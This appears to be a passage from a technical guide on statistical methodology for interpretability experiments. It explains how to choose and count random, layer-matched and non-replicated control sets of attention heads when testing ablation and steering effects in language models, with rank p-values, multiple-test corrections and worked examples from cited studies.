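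The effect under test must never be a matching variable. If the claim is that the candidates matter to copying, controls with the same effect on copying will match the candidates apart from noise, so the comparison cannot support the claim. If the controls are instead chosen for their small effect on copying, the comparison will almost always support it.

### Controls that are too easy to beat

Suppose that ablating any of 144 heads causes only generic damage. The damage averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across heads, and the measurement error in the screen also has a standard deviation of 0.05. The shrinkage factor B is then 0.5, so half of a head's lead over the average is real. The five heads that score highest in the screen have a true average effect of about 0.18, and the five that score lowest have one of about 0.02. On fresh prompts, the top five will lead the bottom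 five by 0.16 and a random draw from the other 139 heads by 0.08. The top five's lead is almost twice as large against low-scoring controls as against random ones, even though none of these heads has a specific role in the behaviour.

The remaining lead of 0.08 shows a limit of random controls. When heads differ in how much generic damage they cause, candidates selected for their effect will tend to beat random heads. Matching the random heads to the candidates on a property that predicts this damage reduces the lead. The comparison is more informative when the researcher selects candidates by another criterion, such as their attention patterns.

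A single hand-picked control can also mislead because it may be an unusually unimportant head. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, froze one layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B and trained a small controller around it for a simulated robot task with cubes. The candidate was a head that scored high for copying in English text, and the control was a head in the same layer with a low copying score. Ablating the candidate lowered the robot's success rate from 63.3 to 10.0 per cent. This fall of 53.3 percentage points was 3.2 times the 16.7-point fall from ablating the control.

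Bektursun then ablated each of the layer's 32 heads in turn. The average fall was 25.9 points, so the candidate did only about twice as much harm as the average head. Three heads did more harm than the candidate, and 22 did more than the control. Heads with low copying scores did not generally have small effects in this layer. If anything, heads with higher scores did less harm. The control happened to matter less than most heads, which Bektursun could not have learned by comparing the candidate with one head. Bektursun also retrained the controller four more times. The candidate did more harm than the control in all five versions, by an average factor of 1.8, but each comparison used the same control head.

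Matching on output size gave mixed results. The three heads closest to the candidate in output-projection norm caused an average fall of 45.6 points, which reduces the ratio to 1.2. The three heads closest in the size of their output during the task caused an average fall of 18.9 points, for a ratio of 2.8. Averages of only three heads are unreliable. Two of the norm-matched heads caused a larger fall than the candidate, while the third caused a fall of only about 20 points. Across all 32 heads, the norm did not significantly predict the size of the fall. The full ranking, in which the candidate came fourth, is better evidence than any of these ratios.

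A control pool can also be too easy to beat if it leaves out every component that seems to do something. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used attention patterns to assign heads to three roles in solving logic problems, and drew controls from heads with no role. In one version of the test on Qwen3-14B, ablating the top 64 heads for a role reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.39 to 0.74, while ablating 64 heads without a role increased it by 0.04. Heads with roles clearly matter more in this test, but many heads without a recognisable pattern may contribute little to any task, so the result does not show that the chosen heads matter more than other active heads. Even this kind of control can fail, as it did in Mistral-7B, where ablating heads without a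 role also sharply reduced accuracy.

### Over-matching

Matching can also hide the effect that the researcher wants to measure if the matched property is part of how the candidate produces that effect. Epidemiologists call this over-matching. Suppose a head copies a name by attending to the name's earlier occurrence and raising its logit. If every control attends to that occurrence just as strongly, many of the controls may be copying heads too. Ablating them also harms copying, so the researcher may wrongly drop the candidate.

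Whether a match is too strict depends on the claim. To show that certain heads do something with the name that other heads attending to it do not, a researcher needs to match the controls on attention to the name. That match is too strict for testing whether the heads matter because they attend to the name, since the controls would attend to it too.

Output size poses a similar problem, because copying may itself make a head's output large on copying prompts. The researcher can reduce this problem by measuring output size on unrelated prompts. Heads that always have large outputs will still match each other, but a large output that occurs only during copying will not affect the choice of controls.

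Matching controls too strictly makes a positive result more convincing, because the candidates have passed a harder test than the claim required. But it makes a negative result harder to interpret, since the candidates may not be specific or the controls may belong to the same mechanism. Adding a layer-matched comparison helps to separate these possibilities.

### When a layer runs out of controls

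In a layer with H heads, of which s are candidates, H − s heads remain as possible controls. If s exceeds H/2, a control set of s heads must include at least 2s − H candidates. Even when s is at or just below H/2, few control sets without candidates are possible. A layer of 12 heads allows 21 such sets with five candidates and only one with six.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, reached this limit in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 48 layers of 40 heads (1,920 in total) that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Some heads, which they called receiver heads, concentrate the attention of later sentences on a few earlier ones. They ranked the heads by how concentrated this attention was, ablated the highest-ranked ones, and had the model attempt 32 mathematics problems 16 times each. Because receiver heads are more common in late layers, the control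 was to ablate instead, for each selected head, a random unselected head from the same layer.

Accuracy without ablation was 64.1 per cent. Ablating 256 receiver heads reduced it to 48.8 per cent, while ablating the controls reduced it to 52.7 per cent. With 512 heads, accuracy was 27.7 per cent for receiver heads and 37.3 per cent for the controls, a significant difference (p = 0.02). But ablating the controls lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, compared with 36.4 for the receiver heads, so about three-quarters of the fall was not specific to receiver heads.

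In the 512-head test, receiver heads made up more than half of some late layers. In those layers, Bogdan and colleagues used the lowest-ranked heads as controls, even when some were receiver heads. For example, if 24 of a layer's 40 heads were receiver heads, the control set consisted of the 16 others and the eight lowest-ranked receiver heads. The overlap probably made the two conditions more alike, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference in accuracy. But such a layer allows only one control set under this rule, so repeated draws could not show how much the controls vary there. A smaller test would have avoided the overlap, but ablating 128 heads of either kind did not significantly change accuracy.

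### Three kinds of control on the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared several kinds of random control on the same candidates. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images and represents each image as a series of tokens. Earlier studies had looked for "visual heads" by showing such models strips of pictures and ranking heads by how much attention they direct to the picture that a question refers to. Those studies had made different choices about:

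- the question, which identified the picture by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.");
- the tokens whose attention counted: the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question, or the tokens of the model's answer;
- the pictures, which were comic panels or photographs.

Kadir and Sonntag tried all 12 combinations and kept the top 100 heads from each, about 9 per cent of the model's heads. Lists from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when they changed the pictures, 55 when they changed the type of question, and 49 when they changed the tokens.

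They tested every list by masking and by steering. For masking, they blocked the heads' attention to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question about what a photograph showed. The score is the fall in the probability of the right answer, minus the corresponding fall when the photograph showed none of the options. For steering, they arranged four photographs in a grid and forced the heads to attend to one of them. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the correct photograph, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one. A steering score near zero means the choice of photograph made little or no difference.

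Each list had 20 layer-matched control sets, which contained the same number of heads per layer as the list and none of the candidates. These controls directed 4 to 6 per cent of their attention to images on average, compared with 17 to 24 per cent for the candidates. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew another 20 sets that also matched the candidates on attention to images. They measured this attention on 200 unrelated images and used it to sort heads into five bins. If a bin ran out, they used the nearest bin in the same layer. The table shows how many lists beat all 20 controls.

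| Tokens used to find the heads | Masking, layer-matched | Masking, also attention-matched | Steering, layer-matched | Steering, also attention-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Question | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Answer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The strongest masking results came from the two lists found using descriptive questions and attention from the question tokens. The model normally gave the right answer a probability of 0.995, and masking either list reduced this to about 0.88. The masking score was 0.116 for the list found with comics and 0.126 for the one found with photographs. Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 layer-matched control sets for each list. The controls' scores averaged 0.002 and −0.001, and the lists scored 17.5 and 19.2 control standard deviations above those averages. Only these two results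 remained significant after correction for 12 tests, partly because 20 controls are too few for any list to pass that correction.

No list beat all its layer-matched controls on steering. Even in the best case, two of the 20 control sets scored at least as high as the candidates. The list with the highest masking score had a steering score of 0.148, while its controls averaged 0.147. Individual control sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with a single random set, as in the earlier studies, could have made the candidates look much better or much worse than random, depending on the set drawn.

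Also matching the controls on attention changed the outcome of five comparisons, each time in the candidates' favour. On masking, one list that had lost to a single layer-matched set beat all 20 attention-matched controls. On steering, four lists found with questions about position beat all their attention-matched controls, although four to eight layer-matched sets had equalled or beaten each list. Stricter matching therefore does not always make controls harder to beat. Kadir and Sonntag did not count the four steering results as evidence of specific steering, because the attention-matched controls varied just as widely, with averages from −0.29 to +0.43.

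Attention to images was also a poor matching variable for steering, because it hardly predicted the steering score. Across 240 layer-matched control sets, five summaries of the heads' attention to images together explained 3 per cent of the variation in that score. The control sets covered a much narrower range of attention than the candidates, so the relationship could be different at higher levels of attention.

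For steering, Kadir and Sonntag also drew controls from any layer. Scores for individual control sets ranged from −0.36 to +0.77, and the candidate lists again scored within that range. One list scored 0.102, close to the average of 0.084 for its layer-matched controls but well below the average of 0.331 for its any-layer controls. Any-layer controls can therefore set the baseline too high as well as too low.

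### Controls built to cause damage

The masking score is meant to cancel generic damage by subtracting the fall on photographs that show none of the options. But the model is already close to guessing on those photographs, so damage can hardly lower its average performance further. Kadir and Sonntag therefore built five sets of heads that they expected to cause generic damage:

- the 100 heads that attend most to the first token of the prompt;
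- the 100 heads that attend most to text;
- all 96 heads in three neighbouring layers;
- 200 random heads;
- 400 random heads.

Masking these heads' attention to the image gave scores from −0.001 to 0.025, compared with 0.125 for the candidates in the same run. Kadir and Sonntag also replaced the uninformative photographs with questions the model could answer from text alone. The scores were then 0.002 to 0.010 for the damage sets and 0.112 for the candidates.

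When Kadir and Sonntag masked the heads' attention to text, the probability of the right answer to the text questions fell by 0.23 to 0.78 for four of the five sets. Masking those heads' attention to the image hardly affected any answers. The comparison rules out the explanation that blocking the image from any 100 to 400 heads would have had the same effect as blocking it from the candidates. It does not show how the score would change if blocking the image caused heavy generic damage.

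Kadir and Sonntag dealt with this problem more directly in another test. They hid one photograph in a grid of four from the candidate heads, and compared hiding the correct photograph with hiding another of equal size. Generic damage should be about the same in both cases. The largest possible difference was 0.716. The difference was 0.18 to 0.38 for the eight lists found with question or answer tokens, and at most 0.007 for those found with the last prompt token. All 100 control sets for each list were within 0.002 of zero on average. Because the controls hardly varied, two of the last-token lists beat every control set with differences of only 0.004 and 0.001. Beating all the controls is therefore weak evidence unless the effect is also large enough to matter.

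Matching on number also helped interpret a negative result. Kadir and Sonntag compared pairs of lists of heads found with question tokens and separated the heads on both lists from those on only one. Masking the shared heads lowered performance, while masking the 9 to 29 heads unique to one list had no detectable effect. Masking random subsets of the shared heads of the same size had no detectable effect either, so the sets were too small to show whether the unique heads are unimportant.

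Steering may have worked as well with random sets of heads as with the candidates because Kadir and Sonntag steered so strongly. They used the default of an earlier study, which adds 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen photograph before the model converts the scores into weights. This forces a head to attend only to that photograph and not to the text or anything else. Heads that normally have nothing to do with images may then pass on information about the photograph.

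In a pilot, they added only 3, which multiplies the photograph's weight relative to the text by about 20. The two lists with the strongest masking results had steering scores of 0.869 and 0.789, while their controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. A third list also scored higher than all its controls, but a fourth did not. Each list had only five control sets, so the smallest possible rank p-value was 1/6. The pilot therefore does not establish that weak steering is specific to these heads.

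## How many random control sets are needed?

A random control set is one draw from many possible sets. If the candidates have a larger effect than the only control set ablated, a researcher can't tell from that result how much of the difference could be due to chance in which set was drawn.

### How much random sets vary

*Inherited Heads* measured this variation in three language models that accept audio. Each recording contained six speakers, and the task was to describe what one of them talked about. For each model, the study selected the 100 heads whose attention to the audio moved most reliably to the speaker the task asked about. It then steered the model by pushing chosen heads to attend to one speaker's part of the recording, and counted how often the description matched that speaker, which would happen one time in six by guessing.

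The study split each set of 100 top-ranked heads into those that also ranked in the top 100 of a related text-only model and those that did not. Each group had five control sets drawn from outside the 100, with the same number of heads in each layer as that group. The table gives the share of 120 trials in which steering succeeded. The standard deviations are calculated from the scores of the five control sets.

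| Model | Heads | Selected heads | Five control sets, lowest to highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 34 | 0.275 | 0.133, 0.142, 0.150, 0.158, 0.158 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 66 | 0.975 | 0.075, 0.100, 0.167, 0.183, 0.233 | 0.06 |
| Ultravox | 29 | 0.383 | 0.008, 0.158, 0.325, 0.383, 0.650 | 0.24 |
| Ultravox | 71 | 0.950 | 0.150, 0.200, 0.208, 0.217, 0.408 | 0.10 |
| SALMONN | 26 | 0.592 | 0.033, 0.033, 0.083, 0.308, 0.383 | 0.17 |
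| SALMONN | 74 | 0.775 | 0.067, 0.067, 0.192, 0.242, 0.450 | 0.16 |

The five sets of 34 heads in Qwen2-Audio gave nearly the same results. In Ultravox, one set of 29 heads almost never steered the model to the right speaker, while another did so on 65 per cent of trials. Those two sets had the same number of heads as each other in every layer, so differences between layers cannot explain the gap.

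Larger control sets narrowed the spread of scores in Ultravox, widened it in Qwen2-Audio and left it about the same in SALMONN. Even in Ultravox, the narrowing did not continue at 100 heads, where ten control sets scored from 0.007 to 0.663, with a standard deviation of 0.22. *Inherited Heads* does not explain these differences, so a researcher cannot assume that a large control set will give a stable score.

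Any one of the five control sets would have led to the same conclusion about the 66 selected heads in Qwen2-Audio, which scored 0.975 when the best control set scored 0.233. For the 29 selected heads in Ultravox, the conclusion depends on which control set is drawn, because they scored higher than three of the sets, the same as one and lower than one.

### Why resampling prompts gives the wrong interval

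Researchers often bootstrap a confidence interval for a difference. They resample their prompts with replacement, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. This works for comparing two fixed sets of heads, because only the choice of prompts was random. When one of the sets is a random control, its heads are also a sample, and resampling only the prompts doesn't capture how the difference would vary with other randomly chosen heads.

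With R control sets, the variance of the candidates' lead over the average control is roughly

V(prompts) + V(sets) / R

V(prompts) is the variance from using a limited number of prompts, and V(sets) is the variance of the true score across control sets. Adding prompts reduces only V(prompts), and a bootstrap over prompts estimates only V(prompts).

A single control set can be misleading, as the 29 heads in Ultravox show. A researcher who drew only the control set that scored 0.650 would find the candidates 0.267 behind, with an interval from about −0.39 to −0.14 when the 120 trials are treated as independent. A researcher who drew only the set that scored 0.008 would find them 0.375 ahead, with an interval from about 0.29 to 0.46. Both intervals exclude zero, but they support opposite conclusions.

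*Inherited Heads* first compared one set of heads with a single random draw, and the difference changed sign after four more draws. With all five control sets, the average lead is 0.078. The variation between sets alone gives an interval of about ±0.30, so the data do not show whether these heads do better than an average random set. The paper therefore reports every draw and gives no bootstrap interval for a comparison with random heads.

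### When one control set may be enough

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, is more lenient and considers one random control set adequate when the control's effect is small and one-sided. When the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction, Xu recommends at least five sets, each drawn with a different random seed. Xu's own experiments tested induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", such a head attends to the B that followed the first A. Xu ablated the heads that showed this pattern most strongly and compared them with random heads from the same layers. Each comparison used one control set, and all the sets were drawn with the same seed.

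Xu tested this practice on three models with about a billion active parameters by drawing eight more control sets for each. The figures are percentage accuracy on the repeated sequences.

| Model | Intact model | Original control set | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05 | 36.05 | 8.02 | 8.20 | 0.65 to 28.30 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.40 | 0.75 to 1.95 |
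| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80 | 6.55 | 6.73 | 3.49 | 3.85 to 15.60 |

One seed was enough for OLMo. In Pythia, ablating the original control set raised accuracy from 4 to 36 per cent, higher than with any of the eight other sets. Xu ablated the suspected heads separately, and also removed them from the control set, but could not find the cause. The selected heads still stand out in all three models, because ablating them reduced accuracy to 0.05 per cent or less, below every control. But in Pythia, the gap in accuracy between the selected heads and the original control was 36 percentage points, compared with 8 for the average of the other sets.

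The weakness of Xu's rule is that one draw cannot show whether the next would also have a small effect. In Pythia 1B, the effects of the larger control sets varied enormously. A stricter screen kept only three heads in that model, and its single control set moved accuracy from 4.05 to 4.40 per cent, which looks small enough to justify stopping at one set. In some of Xu's main comparisons, the control effect is not small. In OLMoE, ablating four selected heads reduced accuracy from 4.80 per cent to zero, and ablating four random heads from the same layers reduced it to 1.30 per cent. Xu suggests that this is because those layers contain many related heads. The eight extra seeds do not test this explanation, because they used the larger sets from a looser screen.

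Other evidence can sometimes justify a single draw. Xu also trained a small model, with eight layers of 16 heads each, to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. In one version, ablating four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from 84.3 to 15.1 per cent, while ablating all 32 heads in the last two layers reduced it only to 82.6 per cent. Unless opposing effects cancel, ablating any random set from those two layers can't change accuracy much, so drawing more sets from them would add little.

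Five draws are now a common compromise. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) put all of a model's heads in five random orders and ablated progressively more heads from the start of each. This gives five control sets of every size, but each larger set contains the smaller ones from the same order. One influential head near the start of an order therefore affects almost the whole curve, and agreement between neighbouring points is not independent evidence. The five orders also did not match the selected heads by layer.

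### The rank p-value

Drawing more random sets gives a more precise average control score, but even a very precise average doesn't show whether the candidates are unusual. If the scores of random 29-head sets in Ultravox have the mean and standard deviation of the five draws, 500 sets would give the average to within about 0.02. The candidates' score would clearly exceed that average, but over a third of random sets would still score higher than the candidates, and this fraction is what the rank p-value measures.

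Suppose that the candidates are no different from the R control sets. All R + 1 sets are then equally likely to come first, second or last. If b control sets score at least as high as the candidates, the probability of a rank at least this good is

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which helps when scores are as scattered as those from Ultravox. If the candidates beat every control, b is zero and p is 1/(R + 1), its lowest possible value.

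Some researchers report b/R instead of (b + 1)/(R + 1). *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that this is wrong because the candidates are themselves one of the possible sets, so the share of sets that score at least as high as they do cannot be zero. Leaving out the ones understates p by about 1/R. The error is more serious when correcting for many tests, because a p-value of zero stays zero when multiplied by the number of tests.

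A small number of random draws limits how low the p-value can go. *Inherited Heads* also compared some sets with three random draws each, and notes that a set no different from its draws would fall below all three a quarter of the time. It would fall either above or below all three half the time. Three of the six sets compared this way fell outside their draws, the number expected by chance. For the full hundred selected heads in Ultravox, the study drew ten control sets. The selected heads scored 0.990 and the best control scored 0.663, but the rank p-value is 1/11, or 0.09. The lead is more than three standard deviations and is probably real, so the large p-value here reflects the small number of draws.

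At least 19 random control sets are needed to reach p ≤ 0.05, and with 19 the candidates must outscore every one. This makes 19 a poor choice for candidates that are only moderately unusual. Candidates that outscore 97 per cent of all possible control sets have a 56 per cent chance of outscoring all 19. With 99 draws, up to four control sets may outscore the candidates, and the chance of reaching p ≤ 0.05 rises to 82 per cent. With 999 draws, the candidates are almost certain to reach it.

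### Correcting for several tests

The Holm correction serves the same purpose as the Bonferroni correction but is slightly less strict. For 12 candidate lists, it puts the p-values in order, multiplies the smallest by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. For any list to pass, the smallest p-value must satisfy

12 / (R + 1) ≤ 0.05

so R must be at least 239. With 20 draws, a list that beats every control has an adjusted p-value of 0.57. With the 250 draws that Kadir and Sonntag used for their two strongest lists, it is 0.048.

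| Control sets | Lowest possible p | Largest number of tests in which a result can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | none |
| 10 | 0.091 | none |
| 20 | 0.048 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 5 |
| 250 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 50 |

The last column assumes that the best list beats all its controls. If one of 250 controls ties with the list, the list's p-value doubles to 0.008 and fails the correction for 12 tests. Passing with one tie takes 479 draws. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately would take 2,879 draws per head.

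Testing each random control set normally requires another run through all the prompts. Huang avoided this by measuring the effect of removing each of the 144 heads once. Each control set's score was the average of its five heads' separate effects, so scoring 1,000 sets required no further runs. Huang scored the candidate heads the same way, which makes the comparison fair. But these scores only measure the average effect of removing one head, not the effect of removing five together, which may do much more harm if the heads can compensate for one another.

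### When the layer has too few heads

Matching by layer also limits how small a p-value can be. If the candidate is one head in a layer of 12, only 11 same-layer controls exist, and p cannot fall below 1/12, or 0.083. Using more prompts does not change this limit. A layer needs at least 20 heads for a single head to reach p = 0.05. Bektursun compared 32 heads, including the candidate, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/32, or 0.031. The candidate ranked fourth, so its p-value was 4/32, or 0.125.

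Three candidates in a layer of 12 leave nine heads, which form 84 possible control sets:

(9 × 8 × 7) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 84

The lowest possible p-value is then 1/85, or 0.012. Drawing 1,000 sets from these 84 does not lower this minimum to 0.001, because most of the draws are repeats. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula for p is exact under certain conditions, one of which is that the draws are all distinct. With so few possible sets, a researcher can score each of them once.

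Many more control sets are possible when the candidates are in several layers. Huang's five candidates were three heads in the first layer and one in each of two other layers, which allows 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 control sets. Huang drew 1,000 sets and none matched the candidates, so p was 0.001. However, heads from a stable ranking beat random heads almost automatically.

The p-value can be too small even when every possible control set is tested, because the control sets exclude the candidates. Suppose that one head in a layer of 12 has a large effect and the other 11 have none. Three candidates picked at random will include that head a quarter of the time. When they do, they have a larger effect than all 84 control sets that can be drawn from the other nine heads, which gives a p-value of 1/85, or about 0.012. A p-value that low should occur in about 1 in 85 random picks, but here it occurs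 in 1 in 4.

To correct this, the researcher can rank the candidates among all 220 sets of three heads from the layer, including sets that share heads with them. In the example, 55 of the 220 sets contain the important head and tie for first place, so p is 0.25. Sets without any candidates are still better for measuring how far the candidates' effect exceeds that of the controls, because a control that shares a head with the candidates also shares that head's effect. The researcher should also report each candidate's effect separately, which would show that one head produces the whole effect.

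### Testing circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, gave an early formal version of the comparison with many random controls. They tested circuits, which they define as sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. For each comparison they drew 100 random circuits, building each one by following random paths from the model's input to its output until the circuit had enough connections.

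Their test checks whether the candidate circuit beats more than 90 per cent of all random circuits, not whether it could be a typical random one. If the true share were exactly 90 per cent, the number of wins in 100 comparisons would follow a binomial distribution. The probability of 95 or more wins would be 0.058, and of 96 or more 0.024, so the candidate needs 96 wins to pass at the 5 per cent level. A rank p-value below 0.05 also requires 96 wins, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. With 1,000 random circuits, the binomial test requires about 916 wins and the rank p-value requires 951. As the number of draws grows, the binomial threshold approaches 90 per cent, while the rank threshold stays near 95 per cent.

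Shi and colleagues applied the test to four circuits that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers:

- choosing between Mary and John in GPT-2 small;
- completing a range of years with a later year, also in GPT-2 small;
- continuing repeated text in a two-layer model;
- predicting the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function, in a four-layer model.

When the signals on all connections outside the circuit were replaced, the two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections. The other two circuits did better than random circuits with 30 per cent.

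The results of removing circuits were less clear. Removing any of the four did significantly more harm than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could also include parts of the candidate circuit, the Python documentation circuit no longer passed the test. Oddly, replacing the signals in either GPT-2 circuit with those from an altered prompt did more harm than replacing the signals in the whole model, though this did not happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

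Beating random circuits also does not show that every part of a circuit is necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for years, and about a fifth from the one for Mary and John, with little loss. As a random control for identifying unnecessary connections, they added a random path to the circuit, which they assumed was useless, then removed one of the new connections and measured the change. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times per circuit and applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested. They also tested whether any trace of the model's performance on the task survived the circuit's removal. For this test, they calculated p without adding one to the numerator and denominator, and reported a value of 0.000 for the circuit for years.

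Later studies have kept random circuits as a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found significant results in all six of its tests against random baselines, compared with 38 of the 160 tests in the same part of the study. It used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This correction can require fewer draws than Holm's. For example, if six of 12 lists beat all their controls, 39 draws per list are enough for all six to remain significant under Benjamini–Hochberg.

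*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. At the size where each circuit first recovered 85 per cent of the model's performance, it outperformed random circuits by 86 to 94 percentage points. Random circuits recovered almost none of the performance, so a few draws are enough to show that the circuits found are not random. But almost any circuit that carries the relevant words from input to output would also pass this test, and drawing more random circuits would not make the test stricter.

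## Can components that failed to replicate serve as controls?

Suppose a researcher ranks GPT-2 small's 144 heads by their effects on discovery prompts, then compares the top five with random sets of five on new prompts. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the top five average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean head on the discovery prompts. On new prompts they keep a fraction r of that lead, where r is the correlation between the effects on the two sets of prompts. The averages of random sets of five have a standard deviation of only 1/√5, or 0.45, so the top five lie about

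2.1 · r / 0.45 = 4.7 · r

of these smaller standard deviations above the average random set. Even with r = 0.5 they beat about 99 per cent of random sets.

Huang's ranking was almost identical on the two sets of prompts, so the five candidates were almost certain to have a larger effect than the controls. Their average effect was 0.412, while 90 per cent of the layer-matched sets averaged between 0.001 and 0.098. The selected heads also had a larger average effect than every control set when Huang repeated the study with more prompts and when Huang tested a second model, DistilGPT2.

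The calculation gives the same answer if the heads differ only in generic damage. So when a researcher has selected candidates by their effect, finding that they have larger effects than random heads adds little beyond confirming that the ranking is not noise, which the correlation had already shown.

### A harder comparison

Matching the controls on more properties makes the test harder. For each selected head, Dahiya and Blondin chose control heads from the same layer that were similar on six measured properties. In Pythia 160M, replacing the selected heads' outputs raised the logit difference by 1.092, while replacing those of 200 matched sets changed it by between −0.023 and +0.056. In another comparison, the selected heads scored 0.319 and the best matched set 0.316. Such controls are matched to the candidates only on properties that the researcher thought to measure.

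Non-replicated controls avoid that limitation. They passed the same discovery screen as the candidates, so they tend to share any property that helps a head pass, such as being in an early layer or having a large output, even if nobody has measured it. The table shows the effect in the earlier example of 1,000 heads, in the version where 20 heads serve the behaviour and 50 others cause generic damage.

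| Group of heads | Serve the behaviour | Cause generic damage | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates (passed discovery and replication) | 26% | 65% | 8% |
| Non-replicated controls | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| Random controls (failed discovery) | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Damaging heads are nine times as common among the non-replicated controls as among the random ones. If every head that serves the behaviour or causes damage has the same true effect, the candidates' average lead over the controls is just over a quarter smaller with non-replicated controls than with random ones.

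The comparison is harder, but the objection about stable rankings still partly applies. Replication also selects heads for their effect, so heads that pass have larger true effects, on average, than those that fail. In the table, damaging heads make up 65 per cent of the candidates but only 20 per cent of the non-replicated controls. A list of only damaging heads would also beat these controls. To detect such a list, a researcher needs to test the candidates on a behaviour they should not affect.

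### Real heads among the controls

Some heads that fail replication do contribute to the behaviour. In the simpler version of the example, which has no damaging heads, about 51 of the 61 heads that pass discovery fail replication. About 4.8 of those 51, or 9 per cent, contribute to the behaviour but happened to show a low measured effect on the second set of prompts.

Real heads among the controls do little harm if the researcher compares each candidate with the controls' average. A real head's true effect in this example is 1.9 standard errors, so the 4.8 real heads raise that average by 0.18 and reduce a real candidate's lead over it from 1.90 to 1.72. They do much more harm if each candidate has to beat every control individually. Against 51 useless heads, a real candidate would do so on new prompts about 37 per cent of the time, assuming independent errors. If 4.8 of the 51 are real,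 this falls to about 15 per cent.

The share of real heads in the control pool also depends on how many the model has. If it had 100 real heads instead of 20, they would make up 36 per cent of the non-replicated controls. Using more prompts reduces the share because each test is more likely to detect a real head. If the detection rate were 90 per cent instead of 60, the share in the original example would fall from 9 to 4 per cent.

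A researcher could also keep only the controls that failed clearly, such as those whose measured effect in the replication data was below zero. This leaves about 25 controls and reduces the share of real heads among them to 1.4 per cent. But in the version with damaging heads, it also reduces the share of damaging heads from 20 to about 4 per cent. Those heads made the comparison hard, so with most of them gone, the controls are nearly as easy to beat as random ones.

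### Heads that compensate for each other

A real head may also fail replication because other components make up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this by ablating individual heads on ordinary text in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B. They compared how much a head's output directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

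This self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. When a head's effect varies this much, estimating its average reliably takes many prompts, and the head may easily miss the threshold on a small replication set.

The compensating heads are even harder to recognise. Earlier research identified eight backup heads in GPT-2 small for the task of choosing between Mary and John. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. When it instead ranked them by how much their effect grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed, the figure was 94 per cent.

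Ablating a backup head alone usually lowers the score very little, which makes it an easy control to beat. Ablating several heads at once, as researchers do with control sets, can have a much larger effect. Suppose either of two heads can do the same job. Removing one lowers the score by 0.02, so each fails replication, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. Ablating a control set that contains both could then lower the score more than ablating the candidates, even though every head in the set failed replication individually.

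Failed candidates could plausibly be backups for the components that replicated, because they passed the same screen. Retrieval heads fetch information from earlier in the text. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) zeroed the outputs of the ten highest-ranked retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Changes in other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51 of those logits. These components include the lower-ranked retrieval heads, but the 0.51 figure doesn't isolate their share.

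*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes part of this account. It argues that earlier studies mostly looked for compensating heads after removing something, and that heads already oppose each other in the intact model. Under either explanation, a head with a small measured effect may be an unsuitable control.

### Why the comparison needs a third set of prompts

A researcher who uses the replication data to sort heads into candidates and controls cannot also use those data to compare the two groups. Let z be a head's measured effect in the replication data, divided by its standard error. Among heads with no true effect, z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A head replicates if z exceeds c = 1.645, so 5 per cent of these heads replicate by chance.

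Let φ be the height of the normal curve. The integral of z · φ(z) from c upwards equals φ(c), which is 0.103. Dividing by the share of heads on each side of the threshold gives the average for each group:

average of the heads that pass = φ(c) / 0.05 = +2.06

average of the heads that fail = −φ(c) / 0.95 = −0.11

The two groups differ by 2.17 standard errors even though none of the heads has any effect. With a standard error of 0.05, the "replicated" heads would appear to exceed their controls by 0.11.

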